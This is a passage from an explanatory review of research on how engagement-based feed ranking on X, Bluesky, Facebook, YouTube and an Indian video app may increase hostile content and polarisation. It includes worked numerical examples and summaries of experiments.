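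5. The mechanism yields a prediction that its rivals do not share. If ranking is what fills feeds with hostile posts, people who switch to a chronological feed should see fewer of them while following the same accounts. If the accounts people choose are the source, the switch should make little difference until they follow different accounts.

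## How ranking by predicted engagement favours divisive posts

In the best-known account of how feeds could polarise people, the ranking system records a reply whether the post pleased or infuriated the person replying. If someone often replies in anger, the system predicts more replies from them to posts of the same kind and moves those posts up their feed. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a divisive feed.

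### A disliked post that ranks first

Suppose a system has to choose between two posts for the top of a user's feed. Post A is a neighbour's photograph of a community garden. Post B is an insult aimed at everyone who votes for the user's party. The scoring formula, invented for this example, gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
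|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (garden) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B (insult) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54 |

The user is two and a half times as likely to like the garden post, but the insult ranks first. This order depends on the weights. If a reply counted for no more than a like, the garden post would score 0.11 and the insult 0.09, so the garden post would rank first. The insult ranks first once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes.

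Negative weights can work against this, because some people who dislike post B will press "not interested". Suppose that reaction has a weight of −80, close to its value relative to a like in X's August weights. Post B then loses its lead if the user is about 0.4 percentage points more likely to press the button for B than for A. But people who write an angry reply may not also press the button.

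The example assumes that insulting posts attract more replies than posts about gardens. Real posts may not follow this pattern, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than moderate ones. A more direct test is to compare the same person's ranked and chronological feeds.

### Anger and hostility in Twitter's ranked feed

Milli and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows the results for political tweets.

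| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility towards the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The ranked feed contained angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological feed, and the results were similar when a language model, rather than users, rated the tweets. The ranked feed also showed users more tweets from their political opponents, contrary to what the idea of a filter bubble would suggest.

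The ranked feed increased readers' reported sadness, anxiety and happiness as well as their anger, although anger rose most. Engagement-based ranking may therefore favour posts that provoke strong feelings in general, with political anger as the most common case.

Users also said that tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. They were reacting to single tweets they had just read, so their answers do not show that the feelings last and are not comparable with the effects on general attitudes that other experiments measured after weeks or months.

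When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, people rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower than the chronological feed's (by 0.18 standard deviations). This fits the garden example if people reply to political posts that they would rather not see.

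Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by these stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Asking people what they want to see may therefore not produce a feed that is fair to their opponents, although a platform with thousands of candidate tweets might do better than the simulation, which had only about 20 per user.

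### Users' values and the posts they answer

In the Twitter comparison, some of the extra hostility may have come from posts by strangers, which only the ranked feed recommends, rather than from how the system ordered posts by people the user followed.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this complication by looking only at posts from followed accounts and checking which ones X promoted to the "For You" feed. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which X's algorithm favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and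 −1 that they were opposite.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm had a slight tendency to favour the ones that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15.

To find out why, Epstein and colleagues examined which posts people reacted to during the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
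|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched people's values, but replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, yet X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if all the other reactions were likes, replies would account for about two thirds of the weighted total. A few arguments could therefore influence a feed more than many likes.

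This explanation rests on little data about replies. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues accept that the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further, describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures don't support this for likes or reposts, and for replies the correlation was negative only among Democrats.

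The study measured which values posts expressed, not how hostile they were. X's ranking favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring and concern for others. A post praising tradition can be polite, so a feed that fits a user's values badly is not necessarily divisive.

### Why the mismatch was larger for Democrats

The mismatch between values and ranking was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In a second study, the same researchers again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). They suggest that Democrats on X see many posts that conflict with their values, reply to them, and are then shown more such posts.

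The difference could also arise even if both groups use X in the same way. If the algorithm favoured posts about tradition and security for everyone, its selection would suit Democrats less well, assuming they care less about those values than Republicans do. The values favoured by total likes, reposts and replies across X were also closer to those of Republicans. Interviewed for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein mentioned the supply of right-wing content and differences in how people react as possible causes, but did not want to speculate further.

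In the same article, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports the reply mechanism more directly. He said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in feeds, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X responded in July 2026 by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

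In the garden example, if the neighbour is a friend, post A's score would rise to 0.10 + 15 × 10 × 0.01 = 1.60, well above the insult's 0.54. Bier could see the company's own data, so the statement is good evidence that the mechanism operated on X. It is weaker evidence for the size of the improvement, because Bier did not explain how the company measured ragebait. The statement also means that the 2023 and 2024 audits describe a version of the ranking that X has since changed.

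### Posts are a poor sample of people

Feeds can also mislead users about each other's views. Most users never see a survey of what others on the platform think, so they judge from the posts in their feed, and some people post far more than others. In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that platforms have amplified a small set of extreme voices, who dominate discussion and give the public a false idea of what most people believe.

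Suppose a platform has 1,000 users. Thirty of them each write 20 hostile posts a week, and the other 970 each write one civil post. Hostile posts would then make up about 38% of the total, though only 3% of users wrote them.

| | Hostile | Total | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Posts | 600 | 1,570 | 38% |
| Views, if ranking shows each hostile post 1.5 times as often as a civil one | 900 | 1,870 | 48% |

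Someone who treated the ranked feed as a sample of users would conclude that almost half of users were hostile, when the true figure is 3%. Most of this error comes from how much a few accounts write, not from ranking. Someone reading a feed that showed every post equally often would still estimate 38%.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested whether a ranked feed changes people's beliefs about others. They used Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each of them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

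- **The engagement-based feed** took the posts that had attracted the most engagement across Bluesky and chose those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before.
- **The chronological feed** served as the control.
- **The "diversified extremity" feed** also used predicted engagement, but it moved toxic political posts and very frequent posters down and constructive political posts up.

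Participants completed a survey every week. Of the 2,000, 1,834 logged in to their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three feeds.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. The chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole, so the difference came from how the algorithm selected posts.

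Brady and colleagues report in their supplementary results that, at their highest, toxic posts made up 15.8% of posts from outside participants' networks and 10.0% of posts from accounts the participants followed. This suggests that strangers' posts may explain some of the hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, so X's decision to favour friends' posts looks sensible.

The Bluesky results also suggest that outrage can rise in a feed without angry replies. The engagement-based feed relied on posts' popularity and their similarity to posts the user had already liked, and Bluesky's users lean left. When the researchers tested the method before the experiment, the most-liked posts included several attacks on Samuel Alito, a conservative Supreme Court justice. Many people presumably liked these posts because they agreed with them. An algorithm can therefore promote attacks because users agree with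 them as well as because users argue with them, and giving replies less weight would reduce only the second effect.

### Beliefs about how hostile others are

Participants with the engagement-based feed came to see people in their network as more hostile towards the other party, especially after the election, according to Northwestern University. The mechanism predicts this result, but two other measures of what people believed about Bluesky went against the researchers' predictions.

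In one survey question, participants estimated what percentage of posts on Bluesky were toxic political content. Before the election, estimates were 3.75 points lower among participants with the engagement-based feed than among those with the chronological feed, although the researchers had expected them to be higher. After the election there was no significant difference.

Participants greatly overestimated the share of toxic posts, whichever feed they had. Before the election, those with the chronological feed overestimated it by about 33 percentage points. Part of this gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic, because the researchers compared participants' impressions with a classifier's output. The chronological feed was close to a fair sample of Bluesky, so ranking during the experiment cannot explain the error. Participants may have formed their impressions on other platforms,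 or remembered the worst posts best.

The other unexpected result was that participants with the engagement-based feed considered it less appropriate to post toxic political content than those with the chronological feed did. Both their own ratings and their estimates of other users' ratings were 4 to 5 points lower on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers also compared these estimates with the views that people in the study actually held. Before the election, the chronological group was roughly accurate, overestimating others' tolerance of toxic posts by about 2 points, while the engagement group underestimated it by about 3 points.

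The supplementary results show that users overestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, although Northwestern University's press release quotes Brady as saying they underestimated it. Users may have overestimated this because posts full of outrage often condemn someone else's behaviour, so people who see more of them also see more disapproval. The result contradicts the simple theory that hostile feeds persuade people that hostility is acceptable.

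The diversified feed brought beliefs about norms back towards those of the chronological group, but it did not change estimates of how common toxic posts were. It showed less outrage and toxic content than the engagement-based feed, and participants who had it enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. It also showed slightly fewer constructive posts, even though the researchers had designed it to promote them. Brady and colleagues attribute this partly to the feed moving down the most prolific accounts, which wrote more constructive posts as well as more toxic ones.

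### No detectable change in what people did

The engagement-based feed did not detectably change how often participants liked, shared or posted political, moral, emotional or toxic content, but the test was not very sensitive. Brady and colleagues explain in their replies to the journal's referees that participants engaged with such content so rarely that the study could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% or rises of more than about 100–175%, depending on the type of content. The study could have missed a 50% increase in how often people shared angry political posts, so it is only weak evidence that people can see more outrage without joining in.

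The feeds also had no detectable effect on how often people logged in. But the researchers had told everyone to log in twice a day, so this is weak evidence about whether outrage keeps people on a platform.

### From hostile posts to hostile feelings

The Twitter and Bluesky experiments show that engagement-based ranking can put more anger and hostility in people's feeds than chronological order does. However, they do not isolate the effect of replies, and the study of values provides only correlational evidence about it.

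Milli and colleagues' figures also help check an assumption behind the earlier estimate of how much ranking affects feelings. Hostile tweets made up 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological one, so ranking made them about 21% more common. The earlier estimate, based on Piccardi and colleagues' results, assumed an increase of 23% and gave a direct effect of between 0.4 and 2.5 degrees. The comparison is only rough, because the two teams defined hostility differently and the 21% applies only to political tweets.

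The lower end of that range fits the other evidence better. If the standard deviation is 25 degrees, an effect of 0.4 degrees is 0.016 standard deviations, slightly too small for even Nyhan and colleagues to detect reliably. Ranking could then make people a little more hostile even though experiments with a chronological feed detected no difference. An effect of 2.5 degrees would be 0.1 standard deviations, which the chronological-feed study on Facebook should have detected, although Facebook users saw much less political content than the participants on X.

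It remains unclear how people's beliefs about others' hostility affect their own feelings. Someone who thinks that their allies detest the other party might come to detest it too, or might be put off. The Bluesky experiment could not settle this. Referees warned that it was too small to detect the effects on partisan hostility found in earlier field experiments, which were often below 0.1 standard deviations, and the researchers replaced participants' own hostility with perceived hostility as a main outcome. They also measured how extreme participants' views were on six political issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. The differences between feeds were generally within one point on a 100-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

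## Feedback between users and the ranking algorithm

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one shows how much hostility ranking adds at one moment, but not whether that amount grows over time. It could grow through a feedback loop in which users click on what they see, their clicks train the system's next predictions, and those predictions determine what they see next. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites evidence that liking a video on a "For You" page changes later recommendations, which is one step in this loop.

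Clicks are imperfect evidence of what people like, for several reasons that De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. People cannot click on a post they are never shown, so not clicking may not mean a lack of interest. They also click more on posts near the top of a list, whatever the posts contain. A post that starts slightly higher by chance therefore collects more clicks, and a system that treats those clicks as a sign of interest will keep it there or move it up.

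A feed can also become more divisive without a loop. If ranking makes hostile posts 20% more common, the increase happens once and does not grow. If some users already want hostile posts, their feeds may change for a few weeks while the system learns this preference, then stop changing once they match it. In a loop, each change in the ranking alters the clicks that determine the next ranking, so users can end up with a feed they would not have chosen from an unranked list.

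### A model of clicks and shares

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio describe such a loop mathematically in *Ranking for engagement* (2026). In their model, people read news about an uncertain question, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. People's initial opinions form a bell curve around the truth, as do the positions of the news articles.

Before clicking, a reader can see which side an article is on but not how extreme it is. Most readers prefer articles from their own side, and everyone is somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top. After reading, a person may share the article ("share" here includes likes and other endorsements), but only if its position is within half a standard deviation of their own opinion. People with extreme opinions are also more likely to share anything at all. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a person is willing to share is

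1 − e^(−d²/2)

where d is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations. The probability is 12% at a distance of 0.5, 39% at 1 and 86% at 2. Germano and colleagues base this assumption on earlier research, including data on more than 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political news on Facebook clustered at the two ends of the political spectrum, while shares of sport and entertainment did not.

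The platform then updates each article's popularity. A click adds 1, and a click followed by a share adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the extra weight the platform gives a share. The next reader sees the most popular articles first.

### Three rounds of the loop

Suppose a platform lists three articles on the same side of a debate. A and B are mild and C is extreme. In each round, 100 people each click on one article. They can't tell the articles apart before clicking, so the top article gets 50 clicks, the middle one 30 and the bottom one 20.

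Half the readers have mild opinions and half have extreme ones, and they share only articles that match their own opinions. Mild readers share 10% of the mild articles they open, and extreme readers share 50% of the extreme ones. Overall, 5% of clicks on A or B lead to a share, compared with 25% of clicks on C. If η is 10, the average click adds 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 to the popularity of A or B, and 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5 to the popularity of C.

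| Round | Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Clicks on C | Popularity afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50 | 30 | 20 | 75, 45, 70 |
| 2 | A, C, B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 150, 75, 175 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 195, 105, 350 |

Clicks on the extreme article, C, rise from 20 to 50, although nobody's opinion has changed. Half of those 50 clicks come from mild readers, who opened C because it was at the top.

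If the platform had updated the order only once, after round 1, C would have stayed at 30 clicks. If shares had added nothing, the order would have remained A, B, C, and A would have been on top only because it started there. If each reader had seen the articles in random order, each article would have received about 33 clicks.

The growth has a limit, because C cannot rise above first place. The ranking would have to change something else, such as readers' opinions or what people write, for the loop to continue past that point.

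### Why rewarding shares changes what people read

In the full model, the long-run number of clicks on articles at a given position is approximately proportional to

(1 + η × shares per click) × number of such articles

In the example, 1.5 and 3.5 are the values of the part in brackets. When η is 0, people mostly read articles near the truth. As η rises, they read more articles from the two areas where sharing is most common, one on each side of the centre.

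Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on, and polarisation as the distance between the average article the left clicks on and the average article the right clicks on. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Misinformation rose because the heavily shared articles were further from the truth, and polarisation rose because most readers choose articles from their own side and the top-ranked articles on both sides had become more extreme.

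With personalisation, the platform keeps a separate ranking for each side, and clicks and shares from the other side count for only 1 − λ (lambda) of their normal value. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when it is 1, the other side's clicks and shares don't count at all. Raising λ increases polarisation but has little effect on misinformation, because when a right-leaning reader swaps an article on the left for one equally far to the right, the distance from the truth stays the same.

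The effect of rewarding shares depends on who does the sharing. When Germano and colleagues made moderates as willing to share as extremists, raising η from 0 to 100 reduced polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7. Most people in the model have opinions near the truth, so their shares moved accurate articles up the ranking. The results also depend on the truth being near the centre of the debate, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may change if it is not.

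Opinions never change in this model, so its "polarisation" is only a gap in what the two sides read.

### Testing the model with live rankings

Germano and Gómez later helped test these ideas on real people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Americans recruited online. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, each with a label such as "left" or "center". They clicked on one, read it and said whether they would like or share it on social media. They did this for four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

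The first experiment tested the assumptions about behaviour by showing 432 people the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click 1.09 times as likely, so the top article was about twice as likely to be clicked as an identical one in tenth place. People chose articles that matched their own position about 1.5 to 2 times as often as expected by chance. About half the participants with strong left or right positions said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. All three assumptions held, but the difference in sharing was much smaller than in the formula above.

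In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used 24 rankings that changed after each person's click, with about 250 people per ranking. Half the rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The other half were fully personalised and gave a like or share 100 times the weight of a click.

Participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often in the personalised rankings, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. In the rankings that counted only clicks, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 and extreme-right articles 7.7. In the personalised rankings for right-leaning participants, centrist articles averaged 5.5 and extreme-right articles 3.2. The gap between what the two sides read widened for every topic except gender policies.

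The results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent participants, because people who used the same ranking influenced one another's choices. There were only three rankings for each combination of topic and method, too few for a significance test that treated each ranking as a single observation, but tests on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks supported the main results.

The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for sharing at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues separated them in simulations based on the first experiment and found that personalisation alone increased polarisation more than rewarding shares alone did. Giving less weight to shares might therefore do little to narrow the gap between what the two sides read if the rankings stayed personalised.

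D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, but Germano and colleagues looked for effects on attitudes in surveys from around January 2018, when Facebook increased the weight of shares and reactions. In Italy, the proportion of people who placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right rose about 5 percentage points more among those who formed political opinions online than among others. Affective polarisation also rose about 0.12 standard deviations more in the online group. (The paper's text gives 0.9, but the figures in its table imply 0.12.) In the United States, the proportion calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other platforms.

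Facebook changed the feed for everyone, so these estimates could include spillovers that experiments on individuals miss. But the groups being compared were not randomly assigned, so anything else that affected them differently in 2018 could explain the results. For example, Italy held a general election that March, although the estimates there did not shrink when Germano and colleagues excluded data from January to March. The Italian survey did not ask respondents whether they used Facebook.

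### A random feed in India

If feedback between users and the algorithm makes users want more hostile posts, interrupting it might make them want fewer. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian app similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, the app showed about 2 million users randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Another 6 million kept the ordinary feed as a control group. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, mainly in the first month.

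Kalra used Google software to score how likely each post was to make people leave a discussion, and classed posts above a fairly low threshold as toxic. Users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the app and saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group, whose members saw 19 a month on average. The random-feed users also shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they had seen.

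The random feed's effect on exposure to toxic posts depended on what people had watched before. Among the fifth of users whose earlier feeds had been the most toxic, the control group saw 38 toxic posts in a month and the group given the random feed saw about 19. In the fifth with the least toxic feeds, the figures were 10 and 13. The random feed reduced the gap between these fifths from 28 posts to about 6, which suggests that personalisation had caused much of the gap.

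In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, a summary of the research for a later talk, Kalra (2026) says that overall exposure to toxic posts fell mainly because users with a greater interest in them spent less time on the app. This can be only part of the explanation, because the users with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts in total but 49% fewer toxic ones. The mix of posts they saw must also have changed.

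Ranking can polarise people simply by keeping them on an app longer, so that they see more posts. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation with language models as users. Polarisation was higher with recommendations than without, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared runs at the point where users had seen the same number of posts.

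Kalra interprets the higher rate of sharing as evidence that users' tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out content the algorithm no longer shows them. A survey of more than 8,000 users supports this interpretation, finding no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and ruling out differences of 5 percentage points or more.

The sharing result has other possible explanations. Someone who likes to send friends a few angry posts a week will share a larger proportion of the angry posts they see when they see fewer, even if their interest in them has weakened slightly. Kalra also estimates that cutting exposure by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but this figure comes from a model that assumes tastes do not change, so it isn't evidence that they stay the same.

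The experiment also does not show where users' tastes came from. Participants had used the app before the experiment began, and Kalra inferred their interest in toxic posts from what the algorithm had shown them. Personalisation could therefore have shaped their tastes earlier, in a way that removing it would not quickly reverse (hysteresis). The results suggest that turning personalisation off would reduce exposure to toxic posts much faster than it would change users' tastes.

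### Bots that follow YouTube's recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. The study used 125 viewing histories from a panel of American users, some centrist and some with many far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top recommendation beside the video, one chose a random recommendation from the same list, and one chose a random recommendation from the homepage.

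The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, as Budak and colleagues noted in their review. The difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it did not change over the 60 videos. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations steadily pull people towards extremes.

The researchers also measured how quickly recommendations adapt when viewing habits change. Accounts played 30 or 120 far-right videos, then videos from a centrist person's viewing history. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right videos had largely disappeared from the recommendations beside the video, regardless of how many the account had played. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts that had played 120 far-right videos, and still showed a few after 90 centrist ones. Someone whose interests change can therefore replace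 most of their old recommendations fairly quickly.

These results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and to people watching on computers. The bots also left out the user's part of the feedback loop, because they picked either the top recommendation or a random one. A real user might pick the most partisan of the 30 recommendations and receive slightly more partisan ones next time. The real watch histories presumably included videos that people had found through recommendations, so they do not show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

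### Changing tastes or better predictions

Suppose the share of partisan posts in a new user's feed rises from 10% to 30% in six months, and the user clicks on more of them. The system may have adapted to a taste the user already had, or its recommendations may have changed the user's taste. The click record would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure taste repeatedly over time, in a way that does not depend on the ranking.

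One option is to insert a few randomly chosen posts into the feed throughout the six months and record how often the user clicks on the partisan ones. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Month 1 | Month 6, same taste | Month 6, changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan share of the ranked feed | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Clicks per 100 random partisan posts | 8 | 8 | 14 |

The random posts have to appear in the same positions each time, because position affects clicks. Researchers also need a record of every post shown to the user, including those the user ignored. A survey can serve the same purpose if it covers the same things each time. For example, *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a data collection in which people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys.

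A change in taste could still come from outside the platform, such as from an election campaign. Researchers could allow for this by randomly choosing when each new user's personalisation begins. If recommendations change tastes, each user's clicks on the random posts should start to rise after that user's personalisation begins, whereas an election campaign would affect all users at the same time.

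A recommendation system probably learns most about a user early on. On an education platform, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, found that personalisation helped mainly in a user's first weeks. They attribute the later decline partly to users running out of well-matched material, so the system may need even less time than that to learn. If a person's feed is still becoming more partisan after a year of regular use, better predictions are therefore a less likely explanation.

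TipTop may already have much of the necessary data. It records the exact time of each view and share, and it normally mixes a few random posts into personalised feeds. If it also records which posts were random, researchers could follow the same new users for a year and see whether they became more likely to share the toxic random posts.

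## How ranking changes what people post

In the model of clicks and shares, ranking only reorders a fixed set of articles. On a real platform, people keep writing new posts and can see how their old ones did. If ranking gives hostile posts more readers and replies, people may write more of them. The extra posts then also appear in the feeds of people who have turned ranking off.

### Learning, strategy and turnover

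Ranking can change the supply of posts in three ways. People may learn from feedback, perhaps without noticing, and repeat whatever did well. Political parties, publishers and professional creators may adapt deliberately, because reach brings them votes or money. Who posts may also change, as some people give up for lack of an audience and others join or post more because their style suits the ranking.

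In an invented example, a platform has 100 political accounts that each post ten times a week. Ten belong to parties, and half of their posts are hostile. The other 90 belong to ordinary users, and 10% of their posts are hostile.

| | Posts a week | Hostile posts | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Learning: ordinary users go from 10% to 12% hostile | 1,000 | 158 | 15.8% |
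| Strategy: parties go from 50% to 80% hostile | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |
| Turnover: 30 ordinary users stop posting | 700 | 110 | 15.7% |
| All three | 700 | 152 | 21.7% |

Turnover raises the share of posts that are hostile, even though nobody has become more hostile and the number of hostile posts has fallen. The share matters more than the number to someone who reads 50 posts a day.

### Why experiments on readers miss the change

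Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement-based ranking a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that this is why the risks to the whole supply of information can be serious even though findings about short-term persuasion are mixed. The article is about misinformation, but the argument applies equally well to hostility.

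By the time the first Meta results came out in 2023, Munger had already argued in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. Munger offers no measurement to support this claim. The piece describes producers as either hooked on feedback or running companies that follow the platform's metrics for profit. Clementson sees ranking as the cause, while Munger doubts that platforms have any reason to promote politics and puts more weight on the audience's visible reactions.

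An experiment that changes a few readers' feeds doesn't change what people post. If one user in 10,000 gets a chronological feed, a politician with 200,000 followers has only about 20 followers in the treatment group, and no reason to post differently. Both groups also read posts by the same people, so comparing the groups can't detect any change that ranking has already caused in what those people write (a form of interference).

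Suppose ranking makes hostile posts 20% more common in a feed, about what Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. After all three changes in the example, a chronological feed is 21.7% hostile and a ranked feed 26%, so an experiment comparing them would find a difference of about 4 percentage points. But if ranking caused the three changes, both feeds would have been 14% hostile without it, so ranking has added 12 points to the ranked feed and almost 8 to the chronological one.

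A recent experiment on Facebook and Instagram has the same limitation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that the experiment cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months and found no measurable effect on beliefs or polarisation. The publishers kept nearly all their readers outside the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of what they would publish if everyone saw 70% less of their work.

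### Learning from likes and retweets

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Half the sample had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. Software marked the tweets that expressed moral outrage. When a user's outrage received twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate allows for how much the person tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, positive feedback for outrage also led people to express more of it.

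Two details in the results suggest that the 2–3% effect levels off rather than compounding day after day. Users expressed more outrage when feedback exceeded their average for the previous week, but if outrage always earns twice as many likes, users come to expect them. Users with a longer history on Twitter also responded less.

People also copied those around them. Users in networks where outrage was common expressed more of it than their politics would predict, and depended less on feedback. Posts that ranking promotes could therefore influence people who have never had a popular post. However, the Bluesky experiment detected no change in how often participants posted or shared such content.

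*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied a Google classifier to 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress wrote between 2009 and 2019. The classifier estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5, an increase of 23%.

About 70% of the increase came from individual politicians becoming less civil. The incivility score rose by 0.33 points a year overall and by 0.23 when Frimer and colleagues compared each politician only with themselves. The rest of the increase came partly from turnover in Congress and partly from a flaw in the data. Twitter supplied only the latest 3,240 tweets from each account, which left out early tweets by the most active politicians, who were also the least civil.

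To test for learning, the researchers divided each politician's tweets into runs of 50. When incivility earned unusually many likes or retweets in one run, the next run was less civil, even after accounting for the politician's earlier incivility. This order of events fits learning, but a scandal lasting several weeks could also produce it, by making angry tweets popular and giving the politician more to be angry about.

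A tweet scoring 100 for incivility received ten times as many retweets as one scoring 0, but hardly any tweets are that extreme. If the relationship is the same along the whole scale, a tweet 20 points less civil than another would get about 1.6 times as many retweets. Politicians may also have misread the response to uncivil tweets. These tweets had more likes in total but fewer likes per retweet, and people outside Twitter who rated tweets tended to disapprove of the ones with the most likes. Suppose 10,000 people see a civil tweet and 3% like it, while 60,000 see an insult and 1% like it. The insult gets 600 likes and the civil tweet gets 300, so the insult's author may conclude that followers prefer insults.

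Anything that widens a post's audience, not just ranking, can mislead its author in this way. Twitter's feed was chronological until 2016, so for about seven of the study's eleven years politicians were learning mainly from retweets by other users. The study is good evidence that feedback shapes what politicians write, but much weaker evidence that ranking does.

### Facebook's change of January 2018

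Evidence about ranking itself has to come from times when a platform changed its ranking for everyone. The best-known example is Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal documents. Facebook wanted more contact between friends and family, and also worried that people were commenting and posting less. Its internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or reshare.

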